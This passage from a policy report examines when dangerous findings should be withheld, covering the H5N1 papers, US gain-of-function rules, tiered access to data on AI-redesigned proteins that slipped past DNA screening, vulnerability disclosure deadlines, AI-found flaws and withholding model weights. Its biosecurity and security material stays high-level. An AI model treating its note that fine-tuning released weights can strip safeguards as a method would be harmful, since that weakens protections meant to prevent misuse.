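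The board changed its mind partly because of new evidence about the mutations' value for monitoring, but members did not elaborate on that evidence when they announced the vote, according to CIDRAP's *Major players weigh implications of NSABB H5N1 reversal*. Outsiders therefore could not judge whether it justified the reversal. Michael Osterholm, who directed CIDRAP and voted in the minority, complained to NIH that officials had arranged the meeting to produce that outcome.

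Even the majority advised Fouchier to leave out any further information that would enable someone to build a virus with both properties. It also urged the government to set up a way to share sensitive findings with people who have a legitimate need, because it expected cases "in the very near future" where publishing in full would be too dangerous. Collins (2012) announced in *Statement by NIH Director Francis Collins, M.D., Ph.D. on the NSABB Review* that the government accepted the advice on the two papers. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May.

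### A licence to publish

Fouchier also needed an export licence, because the Dutch government held that sending his manuscript to *Science*, in Washington, fell under European Union rules on exporting knowledge with both civilian and military uses. He objected that the rules exempt basic research, but applied anyway and received the licence in late April. *Science* published the paper in June.

The Erasmus Medical Center challenged the government's use of export rules in court. In 2013 a court in Haarlem sided with the government, reasoning that the work had a practical aim and so was not basic research. In 2015 an appeals court set that ruling aside without deciding whether the export rules applied, which left it unclear whether they would cover similar papers in the Netherlands.

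The licence gave one government a veto over a paper that the WHO's experts, the American board and the American government all wanted published. That government could not block Kawaoka's similar work. An official who measures a paper's added risk against a baseline has to consider what other countries will let their scientists publish.

Nobody is known to have misused either paper in the fourteen years since. That record is good evidence against a high risk of misuse, but only weak evidence against a low one. If the chance of misuse were 20 per cent a year, fourteen years without misuse would happen only about 4 per cent of the time. If the chance were 1 per cent a year, it would happen 87 per cent of the time, and a 1 per cent yearly chance of a man-made pandemic would be far too great a risk to take for two papers. The benefit is hard to measure too. In June 2012 the US Centers for Disease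 Control and Prevention published an inventory of genetic changes to watch for in H5N1, which is the kind of use the majority had predicted, but it is hard to show that such a list has changed the course of an outbreak.

### What counts as research "of concern"

Most biology is dual-use research, meaning that people could use it for good or ill. In 2007, NSABB had already proposed a definition for the small part that needs this kind of attention, which it called "dual-use research of concern". The government adopted a version of the definition in 2012 and changed it again in 2024. *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, by Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, quotes part of the 2012 version.

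| | NSABB proposal, 2007 | Policy of 2012 | Policy of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the research will yield | Knowledge, products or technologies that people can "reasonably" anticipate | Same, and adds "information" | Same as 2012 |
| How close it is to misuse | Others could "directly" misapply it | "Directly" misapplied | Misapplied with no, or only minor, modification |
| Size of the harm | A threat | A significant threat with broad potential consequences | A significant threat with potential consequences |

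A reviewer must decide whether the experiment is "reasonably anticipated" to yield something dangerous, but nobody has to judge how likely anyone is to misuse it. The UCNI test has similar wording but applies it to the harm from release.

"Directly misapplied" limits how much extra work may lie between the result and the harm. A basic discovery about how viruses enter cells would not count, even if it could lead to a weapon after ten years of further research. The 2024 wording makes the same point more concretely. "Significant threat" sets a minimum for H, again without a number.

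The definition makes no exception for information that is already public. Read literally, it covers an experiment that repeats a well-known dangerous result as well as one that produces a new result. This matters less than it would in a rule for withholding information, because meeting the definition triggers a review, and the reviewers can consider what else is available.

### From reviewing papers to refusing grants

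The board saw the bird flu manuscripts only when they were ready for print, which its members thought was far too late. On 29 March 2012, the day their second meeting began, the government issued a policy requiring agencies to review the research they fund on 15 dangerous pathogens and toxins, according to CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies*. The review covered seven kinds of experiment. If an agency and a researcher could not reduce the risk enough in other ways, the agency could ask for voluntary redaction, classify the work or stop funding it. The policy therefore left Directive 189 intact.

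A 2014 policy gave universities part of the responsibility for reviewing research. From October 2014 to December 2017 the government paused funding for some experiments on flu and coronaviruses, then replaced the pause with a separate review for research that might produce a pathogen able to cause a pandemic. NSABB later concluded that these overlapping policies covered only a small fraction of the relevant work, according to *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (2025), a working paper from RAND's biosecurity centre. In May 2024 the government merged the policies into one with a wider list of pathogens and experiments, due to take effect a year later.

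On 5 May 2025, the day before the federal oversight policy for risky biological research took effect, President Trump ordered officials to replace it within 120 days. He also ordered them to suspend federal funding of "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning experiments that make a pathogen more harmful or more contagious. According to a notice from the University of Maine, NIH told its grant holders to review their work, and suspended or ended projects that fitted the description. The replacement policy took more than fourteen months.

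The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (20 July 2026) replaces the policies of 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024. It bans federal funding for research that seeks, achieves or has a "substantial risk" of achieving any of seven outcomes, such as helping a pathogen to spread, if it could have significant negative consequences for society. Research with only the potential to achieve one of these outcomes goes to a new independent panel, which must check that it will not fall under the ban.

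The policy's definition of "potential" is more precise than most thresholds in this report. Experts in the field must expect the outcome with "non-trivial likelihood", which excludes outcomes that are technically possible but highly unlikely. Like the older definition, this one concerns what happens in the laboratory. The policy does not define "substantial risk".

The harms considered can include information hazards, so the danger of other people reading about a result can be a reason not to fund the experiment. The rules for papers are much less strict. Authors must describe their precautions if a journal asks, and journals "should consider" setting up special review procedures for potentially dangerous research. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, a summary by ASPR, the health department's preparedness office, says the policy is not meant to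 impede researchers' ability to publish.

One provision of the 2026 policy may conflict with Directive 189. As a condition of the grant, a researcher whose project goes to the panel must follow a plan that can cover how information is shared. If the plan barred the researcher from publishing an unclassified result, it would restrict basic research by contract, which the directive allows only where a statute provides for it. The policy does not mention the directive.

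Wain-Hobson, a virologist who supports the new US government policy, reads it as prohibiting experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (2026). If so, federally funded research would produce no such results to redact, but it would also not produce the warning that H5N1 could adapt to spread between mammals, which even the board's cautious first recommendation would have kept. According to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, the American Society for Microbiology, now called ASM, objects that the policy's broad categories will make it harder to respond to future outbreaks.

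The ban has large gaps by design. It covers purely computational work only if an "entity of concern", such as an institution in a listed country, is involved. It does not cover privately funded work, which according to the policy would require action by Congress. In September, RAND's *A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) urged agencies to adopt objective criteria for applying the definition. The policy gives agencies until 17 November 2026 to issue guidance to institutions, and institutions until 16 January 2027 to set up their review committees. In September, NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* page still listed the flagged projects as paused until NIH wrote its own requirements.

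### A paper with a locked appendix

By the time the government issued this policy, researchers at Microsoft and their partners had built a small version of the sharing mechanism that NSABB had asked for in 2012. They studied the software that DNA manufacturers use to check for dangerous orders. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues reported in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025) that AI tools could redesign dangerous proteins so that the software missed many of them, and that updates to the software closed much of the gap.

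The researchers first presented the problem at a workshop in October 2023. Greg McKelvey, then the biosecurity lead at the White House's National Security Council, advised them there not to distribute the early version of the paper, according to The Tech (2025), a student newspaper at MIT. For the next ten months they worked confidentially with DNA companies and biosecurity organisations to improve screening. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* explains that they borrowed this approach from software security, where researchers keep a flaw secret until a fix is in place. *Science* published the paper in October 2025.

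Waiting for the fix made the main finding safer to publish. If the hole in the software had been announced before the updates, criminals could have learned that an order might get through. Once the updates were out, the announcement mostly gave companies a reason to install them. Releasing the data and code was a harder decision, since someone might use them to look for remaining weaknesses.

Microsoft consulted government agencies, international organisations and policy experts about how much of the work to publish. Some wanted everything public so that others could reproduce and extend the work, and others wanted restraint. The compromise was managed access through the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit organisation in Geneva. IBBIS began in 2024, after two other organisations called for a common international way to screen DNA orders, according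 to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*.

The arrangement works as follows:

- The paper is public. The rest of the material sits in several tiers, from low-risk summaries through sensitive technical data to the most critical software.
- An applicant tells IBBIS who they are, where they work and what they want the material for. A committee of biosecurity experts decides whether the applicant is a legitimate scientist doing relevant work.
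- Successful applicants sign an agreement suited to the material, including a promise not to pass it on.
- Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to pay for storage and vetting permanently.
- IBBIS can declassify material when the risk subsides, and another trusted organisation takes over if IBBIS closes.

The last two provisions address problems that cause many secrecy systems to fail. Material that depends on a yearly grant may be lost when the grant ends, or end up with someone careless. Secrecy also tends to outlast its purpose, as it did with the 1936 cipher patent. But "when risks subside" is weaker than the fixed end date on a classified document, because someone has to notice that the risk has fallen and decide to act.

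One weakness is that IBBIS, which controls access to the data, has ties to the people who produced them. Microsoft employed the lead researcher and endowed the programme, and Tessa Alexanian, one of the paper's authors, works at IBBIS. A scientist who suspects that the results are wrong must ask IBBIS for the data. Nothing suggests that it would refuse a critic, but publishing the number of applications and refusals, with reasons, would let outsiders check.

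Microsoft believes this was the first time a leading scientific journal had formally endorsed tiered access for an information hazard. In July, a different journal published a follow-up, *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026), also under tiered access, with the supplementary data available only through IBBIS.

Managed access was easier in 2025 than it would have been in 2012. The screening companies, which needed the details most urgently, had already received them during the confidential phase. The authors wanted the restrictions, so nobody had to impose them in conflict with Directive 189. The people who urgently needed the details of the flu papers worked in public laboratories in many countries, and an outbreak could have started while a committee was still checking their credentials.

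### When vetting is worth the trouble

The comparison between added risk and benefit can include a third option, giving the details only to vetted applicants. Let B be the benefit of giving the details to everyone, and let D be the added harm, (p₁ − p₀) × H. Suppose vetting preserves a share g of the benefit but still allows a share b of the harm, because a bad applicant is approved or a good one leaks the details. Then publishing is worth B − D, vetting is worth gB − bD, and keeping the details secret is worth zero.

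Take invented numbers: B is 100, vetting preserves 70 per cent of the benefit and it lets through 20 per cent of the harm.

| Added harm D | Publish | Vet applicants | Keep secret | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 66 | 0 | Publish |
| 150 | −50 | 40 | 0 | Vet applicants |
| 500 | −400 | −30 | 0 | Keep secret |

With these shares, vetting is best whenever D lies between 37.5 and 350, a wide range. Without a lawful channel, vetting is impossible and the choice is between publishing and secrecy, which a modest change in the estimates of B and D can flip. The board was roughly in that position in 2012, which helps explain how it moved from a unanimous vote for redaction to a clear majority for full publication in about three months.

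The range of harm levels at which vetting is the best choice shrinks quickly if the vetting is bad. A committee that takes six months to answer, or that turns away applicants from universities it has never heard of, lowers g. The share b grows with the number of people approved, since any of them can leak, and one leak onto the open internet would permanently raise b to nearly 100 per cent. If g fell to 40 per cent and b rose to 50 per cent, vetting would never be the best choice.

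### How much does cutting a paper hide?

The argument for cutting details from papers is strongest when the concern is people with bad intentions and middling skills. RAND's working paper gives the example of Ayman al-Zawahiri, al-Qaeda's deputy leader, who began an anthrax programme after studying Western biomedical publications. His group set up a crude laboratory, guided by the open literature. This shows that terrorists read journals, which sceptics sometimes doubt. But the programme never produced an attack, which suggests that papers alone do not get such people very far.

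Redaction gives less protection against skilled people. NSABB noted that both flu teams had used well-known techniques, and the teams had reached similar results at about the same time without each other's details. Even the redacted papers would have shown other capable laboratories that the result was possible, and those laboratories could probably have followed. Hansen had followed Morland in much the same way.

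Yet a delay can help if defenders use it. Keeping quiet about the DNA software for ten months gave companies time to install updates, so the paper added less risk when it came out. Delaying the flu details would have achieved little unless governments had used the time to stockpile vaccine or improve their monitoring, and the minority on the board doubted that the monitoring was good enough.

Cutting details from a paper also makes its errors harder to catch. If nobody outside a team can repeat an experiment, a mistake or an exaggeration may stand for years, and governments may spend money on a threat that doesn't exist. Giving vetted researchers the full details fixes much of this, provided that sceptics are among them. Microsoft's researchers consulted widely because they saw the dangers of both publishing and withholding, but they still decided how to sort their own data.

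### Proposals for institutions, models and data

Microsoft offers its arrangement as a template for other fields. RAND's working paper proposes a procedure for institutions to decide what to disclose, beginning earlier in the research. Researchers fill in a short form when they propose a project, answer more questions during the work, and repeat the assessment before they release results. Most projects should pass after the first question. For the rest, reviewers score the probability and the impact of misuse on five-point scales and use the two scores to place the project in a grid. Its position determines whether the institution publishes everything, limits the methods and data it releases, or in rare cases stops the work.

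The grid makes decisions easier to compare, but it may be too coarse for this subject. RAND adapted its scale from the standard used by American intelligence analysts, whose lowest probability band is 1 to 5 per cent. The yearly chance that someone will misuse a particular paper is probably far smaller. Unless the lowest step is split, a 1 in 200 risk and a 1 in 200,000 risk would receive the same score, although the first is a thousand times as likely.

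Pannu and colleagues proposed in 2025 that developers of AI models trained on biological data test them for dangerous capabilities before release, starting with those that could help cause a pandemic. They would judge a model by what it enables rather than by whether it handles pathogens on a list, since new tools can combine parts of many organisms. They also asked the baseline question of how much a model adds to what people could already do with a search engine. Developers who run such tests have to decide how much of the results to publish.

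Other researchers want to control the data used to train these models. One proposal sorts biological data into five levels, modelled on laboratory safety levels. It would restrict access to only the few datasets most likely to help someone design a dangerous pathogen, leaving most sequence data open. These controls would apply at an earlier stage than the 2026 federal policy, which places few restrictions on purely computational research, but they would work only for data that nobody has yet posted.

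After a tool is built, its developer can still control who uses it. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, notes that tools for studying how dangerous a new virus is could help both vaccine designers and people who want to make a virus more dangerous. NTI's *Risky Business* reports that OpenAI vets users of its biology model GPT-Rosalind, that Anthropic does the same for Claude Science, and that the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine research, is developing a similar programme.

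IBBIS cannot take back a data file once it has sent it to a vetted scientist. A company that runs a model on its own computers can monitor users and immediately cut off anyone whose stated purpose turns out to be false. A developer that lets people download its model cannot do this, but in many academic laboratories, researchers earn credit by releasing tools for anyone to download.

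## Software flaws: withholding for a fixed time

IBBIS will release Microsoft's restricted data when someone decides that the risk has subsided. People who look for software flaws usually set a date instead. In coordinated disclosure, the finder privately reports a flaw to the software's maker, gives the maker a set time to write a fix, called a patch, and then publishes the details.

The main deadlines come from the people who find flaws. The international standard (ISO 2018), which ISO plans to revise, tells makers how to receive reports and announce fixes. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that passes reports between finders and makers, publishes a flaw 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch exists (*Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*). Project Zero, a Google team that hunts for serious flaws in widely used software, used to allow 90 days for a patch and another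 30 for users to install it. On 13 November, Silvanovich (2026) announced in *Policy and Disclosure* that the team had dropped the extra 30 days and would shorten the 90-day period. Three days later the AI company Anthropic announced shorter deadlines too.

| Finder | Deadline now | Changes already announced |
|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | 45 days | – |
| Project Zero | 90 days | 60 days from 2 February 2027, 30 days from 3 January 2028 |
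| Anthropic | 90 days | For flaws reported from 1 January 2027, 30 days if the severity is high or critical, otherwise 45 |

All three allow exceptions. For example, Anthropic aims to publish within seven days if attackers are already using a flaw, and CERT/CC waits longer when the fix requires changing a technical standard.

### Why software has a clock

The nuclear rules set no comparable deadline, partly because a plant can rarely make a leaked floor plan harmless. A software maker, by contrast, can fix a flaw and send the update to every user. Once most users have installed it, publishing the details adds little risk and lets other programmers learn from the mistake.

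Keeping quiet also gets more dangerous with time, because someone else may find the same flaw. CERT/CC's *Disclosure Timing* points out that an agreement between a finder and a maker does not bind attackers, who may already know of the flaw. In the opening section's comparison, p₀, the chance of misuse without publication, rises every day the flaw stays unfixed.

A deadline also gives a slow software maker a reason to hurry, and it discourages finders from publishing flaws on their own. In CERT/CC's experience, when no responsible body publishes flaws, finders often feel they have to do it themselves to force the maker to act.

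CERT/CC advises against hinting at a flaw before publishing it, because knowing that a particular feature has a flaw is often enough for a skilled person to find it. Under a trial announced in Willis (2025), Project Zero takes a little of this risk by naming the maker, the product and the deadline about a week after reporting a flaw, without technical details. Naming a product used to help an attacker much less than naming a feature, but the difference shrinks when an AI model can search the whole product with little effort.

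### Swire's conditions

Computer experts say there is "no security through obscurity", while soldiers say "loose lips sink ships". To explain the difference, the law professor Peter Swire (2004), in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, sorted disclosures by how much they help attackers and how much they help defenders.

| | Helps attackers little | Helps attackers a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps defenders a lot** | Open source: publish | Information sharing: weigh one against the other |
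| **Helps defenders little** | Public domain: it hardly matters | Military: keep it secret |

Advocates of open-source software, whose code anyone can read, assume that their case belongs in the top left. Swire broke that assumption into three conditions that someone deciding whether to publish can check:

- Attackers learn little or nothing that they don't already know.
- Disclosure leads to better-designed defences.
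- Disclosure spreads those defences to other people who need them.

Secrecy works best when any of these conditions fails. An army, for example, knows who its defenders are and can order them to change the locks, so it doesn't need to tell the public. The maker of a popular program can't privately reach everyone who runs it. Attackers can also buy a copy and probe it thousands of times at almost no cost, so a hidden defense that surprises them on the first attempt soon stops working. Swire still thought passwords and encryption keys should stay secret.

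An unfixed flaw belongs in the military box, because disclosing it would show attackers how to break in while most users could do nothing about it. When a patch comes out, the flaw moves to the information-sharing box, because users need to know why they should install the patch. Once they have installed it, the flaw belongs in the open-source box. A disclosure deadline is meant to push the flaw through these stages, but it causes problems if it arrives before there is a patch.

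The hardest condition to check is what attackers already know. Discussing the article, the security practitioner Adam Shostack pointed out that outsiders can't easily tell how well the underground market spreads information. Swire agreed in a comment on Shostack, in *Swire on Disclosure*, that it is often hard to estimate how much attackers learn.

### Do deadlines work?

*Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Ashish Arora, Rahul Telang and Hao Xu, 2008) models a software maker that decides when to patch a flaw and a body acting in the public interest that decides how long to keep the flaw secret. The maker bears only part of the damage from attacks on its customers, so it typically patches later than would be best for society. A shorter secrecy period can make it patch sooner.

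Arora, Telang and two colleagues tested this on flaws from the early 2000s in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010), using records from CERT/CC and the security site SecurityFocus. A maker that had not yet patched a flaw was nearly two and a half times as likely to do so on any given day once the flaw was public. Makers responded faster to severe flaws, and open-source projects responded faster than companies. The study was observational, so it may overstate the effect of disclosure if flaws that become public early are also easier to fix. It may also understate the effect of a deadline, because a maker that hurries to patch on day 44 because CERT/CC will publish on day 45 looks the same in the data as a maker under no pressure.

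Attackers also respond to disclosure. Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, found that attacks spiked when a maker patched a flaw that was not publicly known, then gradually declined. The patch had revealed the flaw to attackers. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (2015) compared flaws that finders had disclosed in full with flaws disclosed in a limited way. After full disclosure, the first attack tended to come sooner, and attacks spread faster and reached more of the target population.

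Working attack code seems to be the most harmful thing to publish. Cyentia's *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 7* reports that when such code came out before the patch, exploitation began 98 days earlier on average, and defenders fixed their systems no sooner. Part of this gap may exist because people write attack code first for the flaws that attackers most want. Even so, the studies together support publishing the flaw at a deadline and holding back the attack code until users have a patch. None compared a 30-day deadline with a 90-day one.

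### When the government keeps a flaw

Governments also look for or buy flaws to spy on adversaries and catch criminals. Keeping a flaw secret preserves its use but leaves the government's own citizens exposed. *Would a 'Cyber Warrior' Protect Us?* (2010) describes this as a trade-off between defending systems and exploiting adversaries' weaknesses.

The United States uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to disclose a software flaw or withhold it. The process began in secret around 2010, and the White House published its charter in November 2017. An agency that learns of a flaw that is new and not publicly known submits it to the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs the secretariat. The secretariat passes it to a board representing ten departments and agencies: Defense, State, Justice, Homeland Security, Treasury, Energy, Commerce, the CIA, the budget office and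 the office that oversees the intelligence agencies. The members vote if they can't agree, and an agency that loses can appeal to the National Security Council. If the board decides to withhold a flaw, it reviews the decision every year.

The charter lists four groups of factors:

- Defence: how widely people use the product, how likely an adversary is to find the flaw, how much damage it could do, and whether users would install a patch.
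- Intelligence, policing and military operations: how useful the flaw is, and whether the agency has another way to get the same thing.
- Commerce: what would happen to relations with industry if people learned that the government had known.
- International relations: the same for other countries.

This is one of the few withholding rules that explicitly require considering how likely others are to discover the information independently. It is also unusual because the government gains more from withholding than just preventing misuse, so the people weighing the harm include those who want to use the flaw.

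Ari Schwartz and Rob Knake, who had both worked on the subject at the White House, proposed in 2016 that Homeland Security run the secretariat instead of the NSA. Critics also object to an exemption for flaws that an agency obtained under an agreement with a seller or a foreign partner. In 2016 the FBI paid outsiders to open a terrorist's iPhone, then said it could not submit the method for review because it had not bought the technical details. The process rests on presidential policy, so a President can change it without Congress.

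The best-known failure came before the charter was public. The NSA had kept a flaw in Windows secret for years, and someone stole the agency's tool for exploiting it. Microsoft released a patch in March 2017, the thieves published the tool in April, and in May the WannaCry attack used it to disable computers around the world, including many in British hospitals that had not installed the patch.

Outsiders see little of what the board decides. The government disclosed 39 flaws in 2023, according to an unclassified report that left out how many it kept. The flaws it kept are probably less valuable and more dangerous now, because the AI model one company uses to find a flaw resembles the models available to other people, who may find the same flaw.

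### Mythos Preview and its backlog

In 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which the company did not release to the general public, found flaws in open-source software far faster than people could check or fix them. When Anthropic announced the model, it described a few flaws that developers had already patched. It withheld details of the rest, more than 99 per cent, because they were still unfixed.

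For many of these it published a hash instead, a string of characters that a program calculates from a document. Changing a single letter of the document produces a completely different hash, and nobody can practically work backwards from the hash to the text. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) sets out the procedure:

1. Anthropic writes a file on each flaw, with the project, the location, the technical details, the steps to reproduce it, and a hash of the program that demonstrates it.
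2. It calculates the file's hash and lists that hash in a public ledger with a date.
3. After telling the maker, it adds the severity ratings and the date of discovery.
4. When the disclosure window closes, it names the project and publishes the file, and anyone can recalculate the hash and check that it matches.

A match proves that Anthropic had already written that file when the hash appeared. Before the file is published, the hash can't prove that the flaw is real. The ledger's commitment dates come from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day a hash appeared online. But the company does not delete hashes, and it marks withdrawn ones, so readers can count them. When an official withholds a document as UCNI, the public has no similar way to check later that the document was what the official described.

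By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had found 37,966 candidate flaws. Outside security firms had checked 6,376 of them and judged 94 per cent to be real. Anthropic or the firms had reported 5,087 flaws, some of them unchecked, to 680 projects, and makers had patched 629.

In the ledger's first weeks, when Anthropic had reported 1,596 of about 23,000 candidate vulnerabilities, Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck calculated that clearing the backlog at that pace would take about 2.4 years (*Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*). Anthropic has since reported more than three times as many vulnerabilities, but the number of unreported candidates has grown from about 21,400 to about 32,900 because the models keep finding more.

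Garrity also noticed that ten flaws had passed the 90-day deadline without being published, and that 168 more would reach it within a month. In November, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) acknowledged that the company had not published some overdue high- and critical-severity flaws, and gave the people who maintain the affected projects another 30 days. The delay probably protected users, but maintainers who saw one deadline pass without consequence have less reason to believe in the shorter ones Anthropic announced in the same post.

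Anthropic had also given some companies early access to the model through a programme called Project Glasswing. At first, these partners could not freely share what they found. Anthropic later relaxed this restriction. The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* reports that financial regulators had been pressing for such a change, since most of them were outside the programme.

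### The HAWK signature scheme

Mythos Preview also found weaknesses in mathematical designs. HAWK was an experimental way of signing digital messages so that even a quantum computer could not forge the signature. Its designers had entered it in a contest run by NIST, the American standards agency. They included the Dutch-based cryptographer Léo Ducas, according to Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026). Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported on 28 July that the model had helped find an attack that significantly weakens HAWK.

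Anthropic shared the attack with HAWK's designers in June. It asked academics to confirm the result and gave advance copies to the US government and industry partners. It then used NIST's public mailing list to announce the attack, and published its own account at the same time. The designers withdrew HAWK the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (September 2026).

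No product relied on HAWK, so keeping the attack secret for a few weeks protected no users, but it gave people time to check the mathematics and the designers time to prepare a response. Publishing in full was clearly right, because the weakness would have become dangerous only if NIST had approved the scheme without knowing about it.

No existing deadline would suit the same discovery about a cipher in everyday use. Replacing a cipher in bank cards, browsers and satellites takes years, so a 90-day deadline would pass with nearly everyone still exposed. Anthropic's new policy lets it agree on a longer timetable when the fix requires changing a specification. The advance copies would also matter much more, because a government that learned of the weakness early could exploit it.

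### GOLD EAGLE

On 14 July, the White House (2026) announced GOLD EAGLE, a US government clearinghouse for the large number of software flaws being found with AI. Under Executive Order 14409 of June, its job is to keep groups from duplicating each other's scans, confirm the flaws they find, decide which to fix first, and help distribute the patches. According to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*, the Treasury houses it, with support from the Pentagon and Homeland Security. Participation is voluntary.

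Unlike any single finder, a clearinghouse could combine duplicate reports, so that a maintainer gets one report instead of three when three companies' models find the same flaw. It could also measure how often independent searchers find the same flaws, which is what anyone setting a deadline most needs to know.

But the government has published very little about how the programme works. Protect Democracy, a non-profit, is suing for the records under FOIA. Its *Complaint* (2026), filed on 1 September, objects that the White House has not identified any participating company, terms of participation or legal authority for the programme. The complaint also argues that the information sharing depends on a 2015 law that protects companies from liability. That law was due to expire on 30 September unless Congress extended it, and a senior official had admitted that without it the effort was "fundamentally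 challenged".

Neither the order nor the announcement sets a deadline for the clearinghouse to publish a flaw. The order gives the NSA a part in forming the clearinghouse but does not specify whether an agency may use a reported flaw for spying before the maker fixes it. GovCIO Media's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* reports that the clearinghouse's success depends on whether companies trust it enough to share what they find. A published promise that reported flaws go only to the people fixing them would have few drawbacks and would probably help.

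Industry has set up a partial alternative. On 25 June about 20 organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, launched Akrites, which offers important open-source projects a shared response team and a single disclosure process, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026).

### Can a fixed deadline survive thousands of flaws?

Project Zero and Anthropic both think that AI makes long secrecy indefensible. Silvanovich reports that her team at Project Zero now finds several flaws a week in products where it once found a few a year, and that attackers with AI tools can work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately. Project Zero therefore no longer waits an extra 30 days after a patch before publishing details, a delay it thinks gave users a false sense of secrecy. It also stopped deciding case by case whether a maker had really fixed a flaw, because the arguments took too long. Anthropic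 still plans to wait 30 days after a patch before it publishes full technical details.

Many defenders think the deadlines are already too short for the number of flaws. The researcher Marcus Hutchins told ITPro, in *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*, that maintainers would eventually "burn out and give up". The software makers Project Zero consulted objected that they would fix its reports first even when other people had reported worse flaws. CERT/CC argues that a deadline shorter than its own 45 days would not realistically help, since 45 is already hard for a large organisation. Ivan Milenkovic of the security company Qualys thought the makers' objections to an immediate change were fair, but told Infosecurity Magazine, in *Google Project Zero to Cut Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days by 2028*, that "the alternative was letting attackers set the deadline".

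Either a shorter or a longer deadline can leave fewer flaws exposed, meaning that attackers learn of them before a patch exists. The result depends on how fast attackers find the same flaws and how many makers miss the deadline. In an invented example, makers given 90 days fix every flaw on day 90. When they have only 30 days, most finish on day 30, but the rest miss the deadline and their flaws are published unfixed.

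| Chance that attackers find a given flaw | Exposed with 90 days | Exposed with 30 days if nobody is late | 30 days is better if fewer than this share are late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% a year | 2.6% | 0.9% | 1.7% |
| 10% every 30 days | 27% | 10% | 19% |

A 30-day deadline can still be the better choice when almost a fifth of makers miss it, provided attackers often find the same flaws. If attackers rarely do, even a few late makers are enough to make a longer deadline better. In the table, publication counts as no better than discovery by an attacker. Users who hear of a flaw can sometimes switch off the affected feature, and counting that would favor the short deadline more.

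So far, the share of flaws that open-source projects patch late looks far above the tolerable 19 per cent. They had patched 12 per cent of the flaws Anthropic had reported by November. Some of those reports were recent, so the late share will be lower than 88 per cent, but it would have to fall a long way to reach 19. Large companies with paid security staff have a much better chance of staying within the limit, so a 30-day deadline makes most sense for them.

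Severity could help ration the effort, but the finders disagree about how to use it. Project Zero ignores it when setting dates, because a severe flaw is no easier for attackers to find than a minor one. But the expected damage depends on H, the size of the harm, as well as on the probability that attackers find the flaw. Anthropic gives severe flaws less time. CERT/CC's policy is to publish especially serious threats sooner, while its guidance on timing lists severe impact among the reasons to wait. Both delay and early publication do more harm when a flaw is severe, so a finder cannot use severity to set the date without also knowing whether a patch is coming.

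By contrast, OpenAI announced in *Scaling security with responsible disclosure* in 2025 that it would leave its disclosure timelines open-ended by default. This is easier on maintainers, but it removes the pressure that seems to have worked in Arora's data.

Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* explains that the company tries to spare maintainers by agreeing a pace with each project before sending it large numbers of reports. That is sensible, but the time limit starts only when Anthropic reports a flaw, so the roughly 32,900 candidates it has not reported have no deadline. Anthropic or its partners have already confirmed many of them. Attackers can find unreported flaws as easily as reported ones. Anthropic could at least publish how many confirmed flaws are waiting to be reported and how long the oldest has waited, without naming any projects.

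## Holding back an AI model: GPT-2 in 2019 and Claude Mythos Preview in 2026

Anthropic kept secret most of the software flaws that Claude Mythos Preview found, and it withheld the model itself from the public because it feared cyberattacks. Seven years earlier, OpenAI had made a similar decision about GPT-2, a model that writes text, because it feared a flood of fake writing. Both companies expected others to build equally capable models before long, so withholding theirs could at most gain time.

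### What a developer can withhold

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model predicts text well. A developer can withhold the weights, the architecture (how the model's parts connect) and training method, the training data, or access to the finished model. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run or alter the model on their own computers. Withholding the weights prevents this, and keeping the method and data secret as well makes it harder for rivals to build their own version.

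| | GPT-2, February 2019 | GPT-4, March 2023 | Mythos Preview, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Withheld, except for a small version | Withheld | Withheld |
| Architecture and training method | Published, without the training code | Withheld | Withheld |
| Training data | Described but withheld | Withheld | Withheld |
| Use of the full model | Withheld | Sold to the public | Selected organisations only |

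Nobody can undo a release of model weights. People who have downloaded the file can repost it, run it where the developer cannot see what they ask, and train it further, which can remove its safeguards. A developer that discovers a danger a month later can take the file off its website, but that does not affect the copies people have already downloaded.

A developer can switch off a model that runs only on its own computers. In June 2026 Anthropic shut down two of its models for every customer on the day it received a government order. But a developer loses this control once others have the weights. In 2022 Stability AI let people use its image generator, Stable Diffusion, online and planned to release the weights later. Someone leaked them 12 days after the launch, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

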